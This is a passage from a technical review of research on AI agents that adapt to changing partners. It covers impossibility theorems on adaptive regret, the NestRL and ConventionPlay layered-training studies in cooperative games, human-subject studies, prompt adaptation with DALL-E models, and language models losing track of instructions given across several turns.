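The agent must make its first move before it knows which partner it has. Suppose it goes left with probability $q$. With the left-going partner, its long-run average is at most $2q+(1-q)=1+q$. With the right-going partner, it is at most $q+2(1-q)=2-q$. These bounds add up to 3 for any $q$, so the agent averages 1.5 or less with at least one partner. Its best plan is to go left or right with equal probability, which gives it an adaptive regret of 0.5 with each partner. It can tell which partner it has after one step, but if it guessed wrong, it can no longer earn 2.

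Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such partners may seem unrealistic in a cooperative game, but point out that a partner might well fall back on a safe strategy if the agent doesn't behave as expected. For example, a cook might collide with the agent once and then make soup alone for the rest of the game.

### Partners who always forgive

The main theorem covers only partners that Loftin and Oliehoek call open-ended, with whom no mistake does lasting harm. If the agent commits permanently to strategy $e$, its long-run average payoff is the same number $\mu_e$ whatever happened before.

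Earlier methods can guarantee zero adaptive regret if the partner is also "flexible", which means that a trial of some fixed length always gives a good estimate of $\mu_e$. But some ordinary ways of learning are not flexible, such as fictitious play, in which a partner chooses the best reply to the agent's average behaviour so far. If the agent goes left for 1,000 steps and then switches to right, this partner keeps going left for about 1,000 more steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If the agent goes left for 10,000 steps first, the delay is about 10,000 steps. The partner always switches eventually, but no fixed trial length is long enough for every case. The TALENTS agent without its sharing step was slow to notice a new partner for the same reason.

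### The theorem

The theorem uses a game in which both players choose among $N$ actions and earn 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. The list $E$ contains the $N$ strategies that always choose the same action. For $N\ge 3$, whatever learning method $\pi$ the agent uses, there is an open-ended partner $\rho$ such that

$$R(\pi,\rho)\;\ge\;\frac12\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2 .$$

The number $\delta$ comes from the proof and can be as close to zero as one likes. As it shrinks, the bound approaches 0.056 for three actions, 0.32 for ten, and 0.5 for very many. With ten actions, there is a partner with whom some fixed action would earn 1 per step while the agent averages no more than about 0.68. For two actions the formula gives zero, so the theorem does not cover a choice like which way to go round the ring.

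### How the partner stays out of reach

The partner's main strategy in the proof is to choose actions at random. While the partner does this, the agent earns $1/N$ per step whichever action it takes, and learns nothing about which action would earn more reward in the long run.

Suppose first that the agent always eventually settles on one action. The partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. Among the $N$ actions, there is at least one that the agent settles on with probability $1/N$ or less. From then on, the partner plays this neglected action whenever the agent has just played it, and otherwise continues at random. An agent that has settled on any other action never sees this response. On average, the agent therefore earns at most about $2/N$, while always playing the neglected action would have earned 1. With ten actions, the regret is at least 0.8.

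An agent that never stops exploring fails in a different way, by leaving each action too early. For example, it might try one action for 10 steps, the next for 20 and the next for 40. The partner plays at random for exactly that long each time and would start matching the agent one step later. The agent therefore earns $1/N$, although it would have earned 1 by staying with any of the actions. If the agent varies the length of its trials at random, the partner waits until the agent has almost certainly moved on. The partner halves its allowed chance of misjudging this with each trial, so its total chance of doing so stays below $\delta$.

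An agent can also mix the two approaches, for example by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether it will ever settle. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that it keeps exploring, and let $x=(N-2)/N$. Ignoring $\delta$, the partner built for settling agents causes a regret of at least $x-\gamma$, and the one built for exploring agents causes at least $\gamma x$. With ten actions, the larger of these two bounds is smallest, at about 0.36, when $\gamma$ is about 0.44. The theorem's bound is simpler but slightly weaker, and gives 0.32.

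### What the theorem leaves open

For each agent, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a partner that defeats it, using complete knowledge of how that agent learns. No single partner defeats every agent, and the theorem doesn't show how often an agent would meet a partner that defeats it. A person doesn't know at which step the agent will give up on an action. The proof also leaves out the partner's own payoffs. Someone who shares the agent's score would have no reason to act at random for just longer than the agent is willing to wait, because they would lose points too.

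If the agent might never settle on one action, the partner's strategy could also be impossible for any computer program to carry out. To know how long to wait, the partner would have to predict whether the agent will ever change its action, and that calculation might never finish. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program can guarantee zero adaptive regret with every open-ended partner that is also a program.

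The theorem concerns endless play, where losses in the first million steps don't affect the average, but the difficulty remains in shorter play. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study a fixed number of games in which the situation changes as the players act, as it does in Overcooked. They show that if the partner can remember all the agent's past strategies, the agent's total loss can grow in proportion to the number of games, so its average loss per game may never shrink.

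### Partners with short memories

Guarantees do exist for partners whose moves depend only on the agent's last $k$ actions. Once the agent has repeated an action $k$ times, nothing it did earlier affects the partner, so the agent can estimate that action's value by continuing to repeat it for long enough. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to whole games. Once the agent has kept one policy for $m$ games in a row, the partner's response stops changing.

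An agent may be unable to adapt even to a partner with a short memory, if that memory includes the partner's own moves. In a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Liu and colleagues, the partner opens with one of two signals. After one signal it copies the agent's first move, and after the other it does the opposite. From then on it repeats its own last move. It never remembers more than one step, yet the agent's first move decides whether the partner cooperates for the rest of the game. The agent has to make that move before it sees the signal. If the signal is chosen to work against the agent's habits, the agent earns at least half a point less per step than it could have, on payoffs between 0 and 4. People may behave a little like this out of habit. For example, a cook who takes over deliveries in the first minute may carry on simply because that is what they have been doing.

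Liu and colleagues therefore also require the influence of the past to fade. Their simplest algorithm requires it to fade so fast that, with two players, the entire history of play can change the probability of any action by a factor of at most 8/7. A partner who goes clockwise half the time after one history could do so at most 57% of the time after any other. This rules out tit-for-tat, and a partner this constrained barely adapts. Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions, but the partner must have a limited memory, keep some chance of choosing every action and change its rule only slowly. The random moves prevent the partner from getting stuck in one habit. Halving the guaranteed limit on regret takes at least 16 times as many steps.

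In games with many situations, assuming that the partner has a limited memory and follows a fixed rule is still not enough for a practical guarantee. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that such a partner might respond well to only one of the agent's strategies, which the agent could find only by trying them one at a time. With six actions, ten situations and ten steps, there are more than $10^{77}$ strategies that never choose at random. Nguyen-Tang and Arora get a practical guarantee by also assuming that the partner responds similarly to similar strategies. The bound on the agent's average loss per game then halves each time the number of games quadruples.

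The table-carrying studies model the person as having a three-step memory and a small chance of making a random move, which comes fairly close to what these guarantees require. Real people fit less well. In the hallway task, some still remembered that the robot had given way when they carried the table, so their memory spanned more than a few steps and more than one task. Everyone's memory has some limit, but the agent has to try each option for longer than the partner's memory lasts. If a person remembers the whole session, the agent can't finish trying even one option before the session ends.

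### Partners who adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal, rather than that they have limited memory. One version of this assumption is that a partner uses a complicated rule only if it expects the rule to earn more than any simpler one. Suppose the partner in the left-right game is certain that the agent will always go left. It would not threaten to play safe forever, because always going left earns just as much and is simpler. If the partner instead thinks left and right are equally likely, adjusting to the agent is worth the extra complexity. The paper proves no guarantee for such partners.

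Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, propose a different standard for reasonable partners. Each must learn to do nearly as well as the best reply to what the other player does, and any two of them must cooperate well with each other. Loftin and colleagues doubt that people meet the strictest form of the first requirement, and think it more realistic that people build a rough model of their partner and respond to that. Their standard also allows groups with a secret code, whose members might open with an agreed sequence of moves and cooperate fully only with those who get it right. With ten actions and a three-move code, a stranger has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it.

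Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, prove that this standard alone does not ensure cooperation with a stranger. But an agent can do much better if it has first watched members of the group play with each other. It copies their opening moves until it learns what its partner wants, then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best reply earns them, on average, at least as much as the opening did. Learning to imitate even the opening can take many recordings. In their bound, each extra step of the opening multiplies the number needed by at least the square of the number of actions, which is nine for three actions.

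Loftin and Oliehoek's other proposal is to limit how far partners reason about each other. A level-0 partner never adapts, a level-1 partner adapts to level-0 partners, and each higher level reasons about how those below it adapt. This would allow partners to react in complicated ways but exclude rules that make no sense against any plausible agent. The paper offers no guarantee for this proposal either. Biswas and colleagues have since built a training method on the idea, though they acknowledge that people may not adapt by this kind of reasoning.

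## Training against partners that adapt back

NestRL, which Biswas and colleagues based on levels of reasoning, trains an agent with partners that have already learned to adapt. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it aims to work with only one kind of adapting partner. The partners were programs throughout training and in most of the tests, and 25 people took part in one study.

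### A kitchen where nobody can cook alone

Biswas and colleagues use a kitchen split by a barrier, where both players have to work, as in Forced Coordination. The players can make one of three salads: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, or tomato and carrot. Each player can reach only one of the two ingredients for each salad. They chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate in the middle, and the player on the right delivers the dish. The pair has 40 steps per episode to deliver one salad, and a round is five episodes with the same partner.

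All three salads earn the same reward, so the hard part is for both players to choose the same one without talking. Each salad is a convention, and mixing two of them, such as lettuce with carrot, fails. A player can learn what the other intends to make only by watching what they pick up.

### Three layers of training

Three hand-written programs, here called specialists, are at the bottom. Each makes one kind of salad and ignores the ingredients for the others, whatever its partner does.

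The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train new agents, the followers, with all three specialists. Each follower has to work out which specialist it is playing with and help make that specialist's salad, so it learns to adapt. Ten followers serve as training partners for the top layer, and the researchers keep ten others, trained from different random starting points, for testing.

The NestRL agent is the top layer, and it trains with the ten followers after the researchers have frozen their networks. A frozen follower can still adapt during a round, because its input includes the play so far, but it can't learn new habits. With $S$ for the average joint score, $\rho_k$ for the specialists and $f_j$ for the followers, the two stages of training search for

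$$\pi_{\text{follower}}\in\arg\max_\pi \tfrac13\sum_{k=1}^{3}S(\pi,\rho_k),\qquad \pi_{\text{NestRL}}\in\arg\max_\pi \tfrac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}S(\pi,f_j).$$

The two searches look alike, but in the second one $S(\pi,f_j)$ includes the follower's response to $\pi$, so the agent can earn points by influencing its partner's choice.

The underlying formal model treats the partner's way of thinking, including what the partner believes about the agent, as part of the unknown situation. Tracking such beliefs exactly takes too much computation, so NestRL uses a recurrent network to compress the play so far into a short list of numbers. It chooses each move from that list and what the agent can currently see.

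### How the best opening move changes

An example with invented numbers shows why the layers matter. Suppose both players need 25 of the 40 steps to make and deliver a salad after they settle on the same one.

With a specialist, an agent that immediately picks a salad at random matches its partner one time in three, while an agent that waits to see what the specialist picks up always succeeds. With a follower, an agent that picks immediately always succeeds because the follower joins in, but an agent that waits never succeeds because the follower is waiting too.

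An agent trained only with specialists therefore learns to wait, and two such agents may wait for each other until time runs out. An agent trained only with followers learns to choose at once, which could work badly with a specialist. Waiting ten steps and then choosing works with both, since the pair has 15 steps to spare. If partners were split evenly between specialists and followers, choosing at once would succeed in two-thirds of games, waiting throughout in half, and waiting ten steps before choosing in all of them.

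### Freezing the layers to prevent private signals

Two agents that learn together may develop private signals, like the misplaced plate in the CoMeDi study, and score well together but badly with anyone else.

Biswas and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, no layer of NestRL learns a strategy that depends on private signals and so works only with a partner who uses them too. The assumptions are that the specialists use no private signals, that the partners stay frozen while the agent above them learns, and that at each layer a single policy is a best reply to every partner in the layer below.

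The proof starts from the fact that an agent's average score over $K$ partners can't be higher than the average of the best scores possible with each:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}S(\pi,\rho_k)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k}\max_{\pi'}S(\pi',\rho_k).$$

By assumption, some policy reaches the right-hand side, so any policy with the highest possible average must reach it too. To do so, it must be a best reply to each partner separately. A strategy that depended on private signals would fail with the specialists, so the followers can't have learned one. The same argument then applies to the agent trained with the followers.

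The assumption of a single best reply is demanding, because the agent doesn't know at the start which partner it has. It nearly holds in the three-salad kitchen, where a short wait seldom makes the pair miss the deadline. But training reduces rewards by 1% for every step of delay, so an agent that waits five steps loses about 5% of its reward compared with one that knew its partner from the start. The theorem also rules out only private signals, and an agent that uses none could still work badly with strangers.

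The researchers compared NestRL with nine agents from separate runs of joint training, in which both partners learn at the same time. The jointly trained agents delivered the dish in 100% of episodes with their own training partner but in only 18.75% with partners from other runs. For the six methods trained in layers, success rates fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points between familiar and unfamiliar followers.

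The contrast is large, but private signals may explain only a small part of it. With nine runs and three salads, at least a quarter of the pairs of strangers must have settled on the same salad. If the runs were evenly divided among the salads, the mismatched pairs alone would lower success to about 25%, leaving only six percentage points for other causes. Some pairs that had settled on the same salad also failed, which Biswas and colleagues see as a sign of private signals. These agents had previously played with only one partner, so they may also have failed because they were in unfamiliar situations, which Gessler and colleagues found to be the main cause of such failures in the standard kitchens. The layered agents had practised with several partners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

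### What layered training does for other methods

The researchers compared NestRL with five existing ways of adapting to a partner. When trained in the usual way, with specialists only, the five methods reached about 95% success with specialists but between 35% and 56% with unfamiliar followers. All five improved when the researchers trained them in layers.

In the table, an agent "chose first" if it was the first of the pair to pick up an ingredient for the salad they ended up plating.

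| Method | What it uses to adapt | Success, trained with specialists only | Success, trained in layers | Chose first, specialists only | Chose first, layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | A summary of the round, trained to identify the partner | 56% | 83% | not reported | not reported |
| Generalist | A memory of the whole round | 53% | 87% | 24% | 92% |
| LIAM | A memory trained to predict the partner, cleared after each episode | 50% | 70% | 46% | 73% |
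| LIAMx | The same, kept for the whole round | 35% | 92% | 23% | 94% |
| LILI | A summary of the previous episode | 44% | 68% | 38% | 76% |
| NestRL's own network | A summary of the round | 63% | 82% | 45% | 80% |

Three of the other methods score higher than NestRL's 82% when they also train in layers, although PACE leads by only one point. The high scores therefore come from the layered training rather than from NestRL's network. The researchers tested each method with followers built from the same kind of network as the agent, so scores can be compared fairly only within a row, and the table can't show which network is best.

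Tests that compared success partner by partner found significant improvements for four of the six methods. The other two, PACE and LILI, each gained more than 20 points, but those gains were not significant. Each method was tested with only ten partners.

The size of the gains may also depend on how the researchers picked the test partners. They chose training and testing groups of followers that did badly when paired with each other. An agent trained only with specialists is itself a follower, so this choice probably lowered its score. The layered agents faced the same partners but had practised with followers.

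LIAM and LIAMx differ only in how long their memory lasts. The agent with the longer memory scored lower than the other when both were trained only with specialists, but much higher when both had layered training. A longer memory may only be useful if training has included partners whose behaviour in one episode depends on earlier episodes, but the two results could also differ because the test partners were different.

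The results were similar in a different game, where two players on an 8 × 8 grid must stand next to the same piece of fruit and pick it up at the same moment. The NestRL agent succeeded in 86% of episodes with unfamiliar followers, while its best competitor, which had trained only with specialists, succeeded in 58%. NestRL also succeeded in 94% of episodes with the specialists, so it had not just learned to insist on one fruit. The researchers don't report its success with specialists in the salad kitchen, where an agent that always led with tomato and carrot could score well with followers and badly with the other specialists.

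### The shorter conference paper

*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026) is an earlier extended abstract of the work, presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. In it, NestRL succeeded in 90% of episodes with eight unfamiliar followers, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. The researchers had not trained the other methods in layers, so the results seemed to favour NestRL as an agent. LIAM never delivered a dish in the abstract but reached 50% in the full paper even without layers, so its earlier failure was probably due to how the researchers had trained it.

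The evidence in the short paper is also weaker than it looks. The test had ten rounds of five episodes with each partner. If these were 50 separate games, the success rates would come in steps of 2%, but all 40 rates in the table are multiples of 20%, as five games would produce. The agents may have repeated the same five games ten times. In a longer test with 25 episodes per round, NestRL's success rate is 93.5% in the text, but the eight rates in the table average 98%.

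The short paper also claims that NestRL's training keeps an agent from settling on a single convention. But an agent whose partners will follow any convention it chooses has no reason to vary its choice. The theorem in the full paper is about private signals instead, which is easier to defend.

### Waiting and leading

Biswas and colleagues found from recorded games that the followers had learned to wait. When paired with a specialist, they chose a salad after their partner in 85.5% of episodes, typically five steps later.

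The NestRL agent had learned to lead. It picked up its first ingredient around step four and chose before its partner in 79.6% of episodes. When it led, the follower's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The agents learned to wait or lead, without being programmed to, because it earned more points with their training partners.

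The pair delivered the dish in 88.7% of the episodes where the agent chose first and in 83.1% of those where its partner did, which is not a significant difference (p = .15). But these figures leave out every episode in which nobody put an ingredient on the plate, which is what happens when both players keep waiting. Choosing first probably helps mainly by preventing those episodes.

The table above gives some support for this. Among the layered agents, LIAMx and Generalist led most often and had the highest success rates, while LIAM and LILI led least often and had the lowest. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because only five methods have figures and each played with different partners.

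### Probing a partner who can't make everything

In a second kitchen, the players choose among six salads, and each partner can make only two of them. There are three types of partner, whose salads have no ingredients in common. The agent isn't told which type it has, so leading with an arbitrary salad will often fail. Each episode lasts 80 steps. The researchers tested the agent with 30 unfamiliar followers.

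NestRL's success rate was 77%, compared with 28% to 41% for the other methods. An agent run by a language model, which the next section discusses, had similar trouble. The researchers trained the other methods only with specialists in this kitchen, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layered training from the effect of the network.

Biswas and colleagues describe the NestRL agent's behaviour here as probing. The agent picks up one ingredient and holds it while watching its partner. A partner that can use the ingredient typically picks up one of its own after 12 steps, compared with 29 for a partner that can't, so the agent can infer something about its partner's type from the delay. In 97.5% of the episodes in which the agent put an ingredient on the plate, it did so only after the partner had picked up or chopped something it could use. With a partner programmed to do nothing,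 the agent still picked up an ingredient in every episode and held it for around 37 steps.

This is a sensible way to learn about a partner, but it seldom leads to success in the current episode. When the agent started with an ingredient the partner couldn't use, it switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. Only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded, and none without a switch did, so a wrong first choice led to a delivered salad only about 13% of the time.

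The agent does well overall because its first choice suited the partner in 87% of episodes. That seems too high for probing, since a blind guess among three types is right a third of the time. One possible explanation is that the agent guesses in the first episode of a round and remembers the partner's type for the other four, which would give

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac13+4\right)\approx 87\%.$$

The agreement could be a coincidence, and the agent may also learn from the partner's early moves before it picks anything up. But if the explanation is right, a probe helps mainly in later episodes, and the agent would do much worse with a partner it met only once. Success rates for each episode of the round would show whether it is.

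### ConventionPlay and unequal conventions

All of NestRL's salads are worth the same, so the agent leads only to make sure somebody chooses one. An agent has more reason to lead when one convention is better than another. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) study this case in *ConventionPlay* with a similar three-layer method. They compare the agent to a new cook who can fit in with a kitchen's routine or try to change it. Changing it works only if the other cooks have the skills for the new routine.

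The bottom layer consists of agents trained by self-play, each with one fixed convention. The researchers pair all of them with each other, record the scores, and group agents that do well and badly with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention. Each middle-layer agent then trains with only some of the groups, so it can adapt to some conventions but not others. The top agent trains with both fixed agents and these middle-layer followers, whereas NestRL's top layer trains only with followers. The mixture should teach the top agent to try leading and to stop if the partner can't follow.

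The researchers tested this in three games, using only programs as partners. In one, two players must choose the same one of eight actions, 20 times in a row. In another, they must meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they must build an object with tools, using one of five methods. The table shows results for versions of the games in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of each game's highest reward, which most of the limited followers can't reach.

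| Game | Fixed partners: best competitor | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Limited followers: best competitor | Limited followers: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37 | 37 | 48 | 53 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
| Task-Relay | 44 | 45 | 14 | 54 |

The figures are for the better of two ways of grouping the agents. ConventionPlay outperformed every competitor with the limited followers and did about as well as they did with the fixed partners. The paper reports that probing a fixed partner lowers performance by 0–5%, which is slightly too low. In a version of Task-Relay where only some methods were better than others, ConventionPlay scored 74 with fixed partners and the best competitor scored 81.

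The difference was largest in Task-Relay because both players could get stuck repeating harmless actions while each waited for the other to commit. This resembles the stand-off between two followers in the salad kitchen, though the two games had different rules and competitors.

Sriraman and colleagues also measured how long each agent held out against a fixed partner that kept choosing the least valuable action. Most of the other agents gave in after one to three steps, while ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six steps first. The robot that carried a table with people also insisted for a short time and then yielded, but its designers had specified how people adapt. ConventionPlay learned when to give in by practising with some partners who could follow and others who couldn't.

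An agent that has learned to lead could clash with another leader. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Sriraman and colleagues measured each agent's score as a share of the best score possible with its partner. In the matching game with unequal values, ConventionPlay reached 75% with limited followers, ten percentage points more than the next best agent. Paired with a copy of itself, it reached only 60%, while the competitors reached between 71% and 92% with their own copies. In the landmark game, ConventionPlay did as well with its copy as the others did with theirs. The problem may therefore depend on the game, but it is still a reason for caution because people also lead.

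### Twenty-five people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 participants through Prolific to compare NestRL with PACE, the strongest competitor when trained without layers. The study used the three-salad kitchen, where both players can make everything, so it tested leading but not probing. Each person played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with each agent, and the researchers varied the order of the agents. Participants earned a bonus of about 63 cents for each round in which the pair delivered all five dishes.

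| | PACE | NestRL |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a delivered dish | 52.0% | 79.6% |
| Success over the five episodes of a round | roughly flat | rising |
| Felt rushed (1–7) | 6.64 | 4.92 |
| Agent adapted to the player (1–7) | 2.56 | 4.42 |
| Agent was proactive (1–7) | 2.92 | 4.24 |

The differences in deliveries (p = .024) and in how fast success rose within a round (p = .008) were significant. People also felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. Its advantage in proactivity was not significant (p = .071), although it had been trained to lead. People may have rated the agent's adaptiveness partly by how well the game went.

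With only 25 people, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference in deliveries. But both success rates are close to those with simulated partners (56% for PACE and 82% for NestRL), so the followers may be a reasonable stand-in for people in this kitchen, at least on average.

The study can't show that NestRL is a better agent than a version of PACE trained in layers, because PACE was not trained that way. It comes closer to showing that layered training helps agents play with people, because the two agents have the same basic network, but PACE also has an extra training reward for identifying its partner. The cleanest comparison would be between NestRL and the same network trained only with specialists.

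The practice before the study may also have favoured NestRL. Everyone first played 11 episodes with rule-based partners, which could each prefer a different salad. Similar training taught the followers to wait and see what their partner wanted. If the practice taught people to do the same, they would suit an agent that leads. People without this practice, or who practised with another person, might lead more often.

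The rise in success within a round looks more like mutual adaptation than any other result. NestRL's network stayed fixed, but its summary of the round grew, so the agent could have learned about the person while the person learned about the agent. Clearing the agent's summary after every episode for half of the participants would show how much of the rise came from the agent. The researchers report no figures for who chose first when the partner was a person, so it is unclear whether people waited and followed, as the simulated partners did, or whether the agent sometimes had to follow them.

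## What carries over to deployed AI assistants

Most of the agents described so far were small networks trained for a single game. AI assistants run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and then from ratings of their answers. A person may also use the same assistant for weeks, but the human studies described below cover single sessions of up to about 45 minutes, so any conclusion about longer use is an inference.

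### A language model in the salad kitchens

The closest link between the games and today's assistants is a test that Biswas and colleagues ran alongside NestRL. They connected GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, to their kitchens through ProAgent, an existing program that lets a model choose from a short list of skills, such as picking up an ingredient, chopping or waiting. At each decision, the model received a written description of the kitchen and a summary of what both players had done in earlier episodes of the round. It wrote a prediction of its partner's intention and then a plan, and a path-finding routine carried out the moves. The researchers also tried letting language models choose every step, but the models often failed even at tasks that need no partner.

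GPT-6.1 had no training in these kitchens, and all its partners were programs. With the specialists, who always make the same salads, it succeeded in every episode. With followers who could make all three salads, it succeeded in 89% of episodes and NestRL in 82% (a 7-point difference, 95% confidence interval 2 to 11). Two of the other methods trained in layers did about as well as GPT-6.1. A general model can therefore match specially trained agents when its partner will go along with whatever it chooses.

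In the kitchen with six salads, where each partner can make only two, GPT-6.1 succeeded in 33% of episodes and NestRL in 77%. Biswas and colleagues report that GPT-6.1's success rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth. This is slow progress, because there are only three types of partner, and an agent that ruled out one type after each failure would identify its partner's type by the third episode. Either GPT-6.1 drew weak conclusions from its summaries, or it identified the type and still mistimed the work. Some of the rise may have come from the followers, who remembered the round too.

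An assistant in a chat could ask what its partner can do, which the players in this kitchen could not. The result probably applies better to agents that work beside people without much conversation, for example by editing the same document.

### Live games with people

The 25 people in the NestRL study did not play with GPT-6.1, but *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did test agents derived from a language model with people. In its game, one player controls a vehicle and the other controls a pedestrian whose path crosses the vehicle's. Each player loses points for speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross earns 50 points, and a collision wipes out both scores and adds a penalty. The players are scored separately, so their interests partly conflict. A game lasts about six seconds.

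The researchers first recorded 96 people playing 3,456 games with each other. They then let five language models take over one player for two seconds at a time, while the other player's recorded movements continued. Three models raised the predicted risk of a collision without becoming more likely to cross first. GPT-5.4-Mini lowered the risk but yielded too often. Telling the models to infer the other player's intention before acting did not significantly improve their results.

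A prompt with three principles that the researchers had drawn from successful human games did help. The players should make clear early who will go first, one should yield when the other goes ahead, and both should respect who has the advantage. Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to imitate one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt they tested. People then played with these networks. The combined score of the two players was nearly four times as high with the three principles as with a plain prompt, and 43% higher than in games between people. It was only 12% higher than with a prompt that told the model to put avoiding collisions first, so caution accounts for most of the gain over the plain prompt.

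The study provides little evidence about partners who change, because Yang and colleagues arranged the games to prevent people from learning about each other. Participants never knew whom they were playing, and a third of each person's games were against a scripted program. The results show how well an agent fits in with a stranger at a first meeting.

Yang and colleagues also trained imitators on human games of different quality and paired all their agents with one another. The imitator trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range. They suggest this was because it had never seen how to recover from a bad start. If the same is true of conversation, training an assistant only on exchanges that go smoothly would leave it badly prepared for those that don't.

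### How people change the way they ask

People who use an assistant change their requests as they learn what works. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this in 1,893 people using OpenAI's image generators. Each person saw a target image and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The researchers randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, and did not say which.

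People with DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap widened with each attempt.

The researchers ran each group's prompts through both models to separate the effect of the better model from that of the better prompts. Replaying a recorded person fails in Overcooked because the recording can't respond to a different agent. Replaying prompts works better here because the image generators had no memory of earlier prompts. The table shows the gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

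| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 (not significant) | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the improvement came from the model and half from people changing their prompts. As with people and adaptive agents, however, the split depends on which change is counted first. If the model change comes first, the new prompts add 0.0079, or 48% of the total. If the prompt change comes first, the new prompts add only 0.0020, or 12%. The longer prompts helped little on the old model, so most of their benefit came from how well they suited the new one.

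GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts cut the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58%. The rewrites often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which is harmful when someone wants to copy a particular image. They may also have made learning harder, since people who can't see the rewritten prompt can't tell which of their own words produced the result, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. An assistant that silently reinterprets requests could cause the same problem.

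### When the model is updated

For the person using it, a model update is a scheduled switch. The assistant's behaviour changes at a time that the company chooses, and this time the human has to notice and adjust. In the notation used for the 2019 study, someone who is used to the old model $\pi$ plays in the way $h_\pi$. Replacing it with $\pi'$ helps them immediately only if

$$S(\pi',h_\pi) > S(\pi,h_\pi).$$

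In the image experiment, prompts written for DALL-E 2 did better on DALL-E 3, so on average the upgrade would have helped even people who kept writing prompts the same way. But people who had learned to write for DALL-E 3 would have lost nearly 90% of their gain if the company had returned them to DALL-E 2.

But no participant switched models during the experiment, since each person used one model for a single session of at most 25 minutes. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tune their prompts closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with their data. A direct test would give people one model for several weeks, update it for a random half, and compare that half with those who kept the old version and with newcomers who started on the new one. If the people whose model was updated did worse than the newcomers, their old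 habits would be getting in the way.

An upgrade can also help on average and still break a particular person's routine. Someone who has built reliable prompts for a weekly task has more to lose than someone trying an image generator for the first time.

### Requests that unfold over a conversation

In a long conversation, the assistant also has to keep up with the person. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, maths and summarising, and split each into pieces. A simulated user, run by GPT-4o-mini, then revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to make enough snowballs for a fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 per hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. The last fact changes the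 answer from three hours to five.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their average performance was 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message did about 95% as well as with the original, so dividing the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself. Performance dropped even when the pieces were spread over only two messages.

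The models' consistency declined much more than the quality of their best attempts. For each instruction, the researchers ran ten conversations and compared a score near the top of the range with one near the bottom. The top scores fell by 16%, while the gap between top and bottom more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, guess missing details, and then build on their own wrong answers.

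GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the full instruction all at once and 59 when the pieces arrived one by one. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised the score from 59 to 65. Restating everything once at the end raised it to 77, but in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which message is the last.

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10 to 20%.

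Training can remove much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to hold back while information is still arriving, then answer as it would if it had received the whole request at once. The method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 44.7% to 71.7% on requests that arrive in parts. The paper calls this kind of failure "largely closeable". The followers in the salad kitchen similarly learned to wait until their partner's aim was clear, and the method could have the same drawback. If the assistant keeps waiting after a person has said everything they intend to, the conversation stalls.

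### Requests that change

In all these conversations the user wanted the same thing throughout and revealed it slowly, like a stationary partner whose type the agent has to discover. A user who changes their mind is harder to follow, because the assistant must also discard what it learned earlier. Laban expects such users to cause larger losses.

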